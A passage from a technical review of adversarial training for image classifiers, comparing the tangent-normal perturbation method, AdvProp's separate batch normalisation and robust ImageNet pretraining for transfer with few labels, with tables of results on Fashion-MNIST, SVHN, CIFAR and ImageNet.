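A toy problem shows why two perturbation budgets can help. The points lie around two concentric rings, one for each class, with radii of 0.9 and 1.1. Each ring has three labelled points. A perturbation across the gap must stay below 0.2 to avoid reaching the other ring, while one along the ring can safely be much longer. VAT's error was 23.80%. The tangent-normal method's error was 12.45% with a roughly estimated manifold, and zero with the true manifold and entropy minimisation.

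The table gives standard errors on images. The last two columns come from versions with only one of the two penalties.

| Data set and labels | VAT | Tangent and normal | Tangent only | Normal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 100 | 27.69% | 23.35% | 26.45% | 27.83% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 200 | 20.85% | 17.23% | 20.53% | 24.81% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1,000 | 14.51% | 12.86% | 14.02% | 15.44% |
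| SVHN, 1,000 | 4.28% | 3.80% | 5.62% | 4.05% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 13.15% | 12.06% | 13.87% | 15.91% |

On Fashion-MNIST, the improvement over VAT grew from 1.7 points with 1,000 labels to 4.3 with 100. Both methods got much worse as labels became scarce, but VAT got worse faster. Yu and colleagues used only 100 further labelled images to choose the settings for Fashion-MNIST. However, they tuned two budgets and another setting, while VAT has one budget, so some of the improvement may come from the extra flexibility.

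Tangent perturbations, which follow realistic directions, did worse on their own than VAT on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On SVHN, they also did worse than normal perturbations alone. This suggests that off-manifold perturbations are not always harmful, since removing them did not help.

### Separate normalisation for perturbed images

AdvProp, a method that Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, introduced, uses ordinary pixel attacks and changes how the network processes the result. It concerns batch normalisation, a standard step inside image networks that rescales each internal signal $h$:

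$$\hat h = \gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta.$$

Batch normalisation computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ from the current batch of images, while the scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ are learned during training. Xie and colleagues suspected that unmodified and perturbed images have such different statistics that normalising them together distorts both.

AdvProp therefore gives the network two sets of normalisation layers and shares all its other weights. For each batch, it:

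1. attacks the images, using the auxiliary normalisation layers;
2. computes the loss on the unmodified images with the main layers and on the perturbed images with the auxiliary ones;
3. adds the two losses and updates the network.

After training, the auxiliary layers are no longer needed, and the network classifies test images with the main layers alone.

In the clearest comparison, Xie and colleagues kept the network, images and attack fixed. They trained ResNets, a common family of networks, on ImageNet with perturbations of up to 4/255. Mixed training here means training on both unmodified and perturbed images with shared normalisation.

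| Network | Standard training | Mixed training | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 78.3% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | 77.0% | 79.8% |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | 77.9% | 80.1% |

Separating the normalisation turned an accuracy loss of 1.4 to 3.2 points into a gain of 0.4 to 0.8. EfficientNet is a more accurate family of networks, and AdvProp raised the standard accuracy of its B7 network from 84.5% to 85.2%. The improvement was larger on ImageNet-A, a collection of unmodified photographs that networks tend to misclassify, where accuracy rose from 37.7% to 44.7%.

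But mixed training with shared normalisation also raised B7's accuracy, to 85.1%, so shared normalisation doesn't always reduce accuracy. Xie and colleagues suggest that large networks can represent clean and adversarial images together, though even the largest ResNet lost accuracy. The smallest EfficientNet did best with a perturbation budget of 1/255, while B7 did best with larger budgets.

*Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested the explanation on CIFAR-10 by separating the parts of the normalisation step one at a time. It used a perturbation budget of 8/255 and measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

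| What the network keeps separate | Layers used in testing | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Shared | 88.06% | 7.03% |
| Means and standard deviations | Main | 89.22% | 42.95% |
| Scales and shifts | Main | 94.74% | 0.04% |
| Both | Main | 94.91% | 0.10% |
| Both | Auxiliary | 82.77% | 46.19% |

Separate scales and shifts recovered almost all the standard accuracy, while separate statistics added only about one point. Zhang and colleagues also normalised perturbed images with the statistics of unmodified ones during training, and this hardly affected the results. Mixed statistics are therefore probably not the main cause of the harm, at least on CIFAR-10.

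They propose instead that the network is learning two tasks, accuracy and robustness, and that separate scales and shifts let one set of weights serve both. The last two rows of the table support this. With its main layers, the network is about as accurate as a CIFAR-10 classifier usually is after standard training, but it has no robustness. With its auxiliary layers, it has the robustness that adversarial training usually gives, along with the usual loss of accuracy.

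Two other papers give partial support. In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (2020), which includes tests on medical images, the learned scales for perturbed images shrank as attacks became stronger, while those for unmodified images stayed the same. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) separates the normalisation of mildly and strongly distorted images. Separating either the statistics or the scales and shifts was effective there, and separating both worked best.

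AdvProp improved accuracy on ImageNet using about 1.2 million labelled images and much more computation than standard training. When *Fast AdvProp* (2022) cut AdvProp to 15 epochs to match the computation of standard training, accuracy fell sharply to 66.8%. These experiments therefore show that perturbed images can help when labels and computation are plentiful, but not whether they would help with 40 labels.

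### Robust pretraining and few target labels

A network can also learn from perturbed images first and unmodified ones later. Xie and colleagues ended adversarial training on ImageNet with a period on unmodified images. Compared with standard training, this raised B7's accuracy by 0.3 points but lowered a smaller network's by 0.2 points. Two other groups trained networks on ImageNet with and without attacks, then retrained some or all of each network, without attacks, on a different data set for a new task. The network design, the target images and the second stage were the same whether or not the first stage used attacks, so any difference came from the first stage.

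Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, varied the number of labelled target images. They trained their robust source network on perturbations with a total length of at most 3. Its standard accuracy on ImageNet was only 57.90%, against 76.13% for the standard source network. The table shows standard accuracy on the target, with each arrow going from the standard source's result to the robust source's.

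| Labelled target images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48.5% → 51.9% | 8.0% → 8.5% | 23.5% → 37.9% |
| 400 | 66.8% → 71.7% | 18.6% → 21.7% | 37.3% → 62.0% |
| 1,600 | 79.7% → 83.8% | 37.9% → 45.6% | 62.1% → 77.8% |
| 6,400 | 87.3% → 90.9% | 62.3% → 66.1% | 82.6% → 90.5% |
| 25,600 | 93.9% → 94.9% | 75.1% → 75.7% | 92.2% → 94.4% |
| All | 95.4% → 95.9% | 78.5% → 79.2% | 95.3% → 96.0% |

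The robust source was better at every size, and its advantage was much larger with hundreds of images than with tens of thousands. Among the sizes tested, the gain was largest at 20 labels per class on CIFAR-10, 40 on SVHN and 16 on CIFAR-100, and it was smaller with fewer labels. With one label per class on CIFAR-100, it was only half a point.

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested transfer to twelve target datasets from source models trained with ten perturbation budgets, including zero. When they retrained the whole network and chose the best budget for each target, robust sources did at least as well as standard ones on nearly all the targets, with gains of up to three points. The best budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 but about 0.3 or less for most other targets.

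Salman and colleagues suspected that image resolution explained this. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, and enlarging them for an ImageNet network leaves only coarse differences between classes, which a robust network can still detect. They tested this by shrinking images from the other target datasets to 32 pixels and enlarging them again. The table shows the standard accuracy of a ResNet-50 with fixed features and a final linear layer trained on the target dataset.

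| Target and labelled images | Resolution | Standard source | Budget 0.5 | Budget 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, 2,040 | Original | 91.28% | 90.52% | 86.49% |
| Flowers, 2,040 | Reduced | 66.65% | 76.52% | 78.31% |
| Pets, 3,680 | Original | 90.92% | 89.57% | 82.54% |
| Pets, 3,680 | Reduced | 53.98% | 69.31% | 69.43% |
| Caltech-101, 3,030 | Original | 88.95% | 91.04% | 87.43% |
| Caltech-101, 3,030 | Reduced | 56.55% | 73.11% | 78.86% |

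On Flowers, which has only 20 labels per class, the source with a budget of 3 was nearly five points worse than the standard source at the original resolution but nearly 12 points better at reduced resolution. Scarce labels alone therefore don't make robust pretraining useful. Utrera and colleagues used enlarged small images for all six of their targets, so their results may not extend to detailed photographs with few labels.

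Utrera and colleagues attribute the advantage to robust networks relying more on shape than texture, and their robust network was more accurate on pictures with altered textures. But Salman and colleagues found that, on every target they compared, robust networks transferred better than networks trained specifically to ignore texture, so texture can't be the whole explanation.

*Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) partly disagrees. It finds that a robust source beats adversarial training from scratch on the target when there are very few images per class, but it reports lower standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a robust source than with a standard one. Utrera and colleagues attribute this to the paper's limit on the change to each colour value, rather than on the total length of the perturbation. But their own data cast doubt on this explanation, since a source they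 trained with a limit of 4/255 on each colour value also beat the standard source on both data sets. The disagreement probably has more to do with how the networks were trained or retrained.

The most recent theory supports the transfer of robustness more than the gain in accuracy. Kumano proves that, in the model described earlier, adversarial pretraining produces the best possible robust learner for new tasks without further attacks, while standard pretraining does not, even with unlimited data. But Kumano found a loss of standard accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, whereas Salman and Utrera found gains on their target datasets, perhaps because the weights of Kumano's networks stay fixed on a new task and can't readjust as the others could.

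### Conditions behind the gains

Small perturbation budgets explain only some of these results. They suit small networks in AdvProp and transfer to detailed photographs, but the best source model for transfer to CIFAR-10 used a budget that lowered a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy by 13 points. The budget of 0.3 that helped on MNIST is also large. Realistic perturbation directions also explain only some of the results, since AdvProp and both transfer studies used ordinary pixel attacks.

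Most of the methods that improved accuracy had plentiful data at the stage that used perturbations. AdvProp and the robust source networks were trained on over a million labelled images. In the transfer experiments, labels became scarce only after adversarial training had ended. The tangent-normal method had few labels but tens of thousands of unlabelled images, and Stutz and colleagues' classifiers relied on separately trained generative models. The exception is MNIST, where small subsets were enough, but its digits are unusually simple.

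Most of the gains also came from methods that don't require the final classifier to withstand pixel attacks. AdvProp classifies with the layers trained on unmodified images, the transfer studies finish with standard training, and the tangent-normal method is designed only for standard accuracy. Someone who needs robust accuracy from a few labelled photographs still needs a classifier that withstands these attacks.
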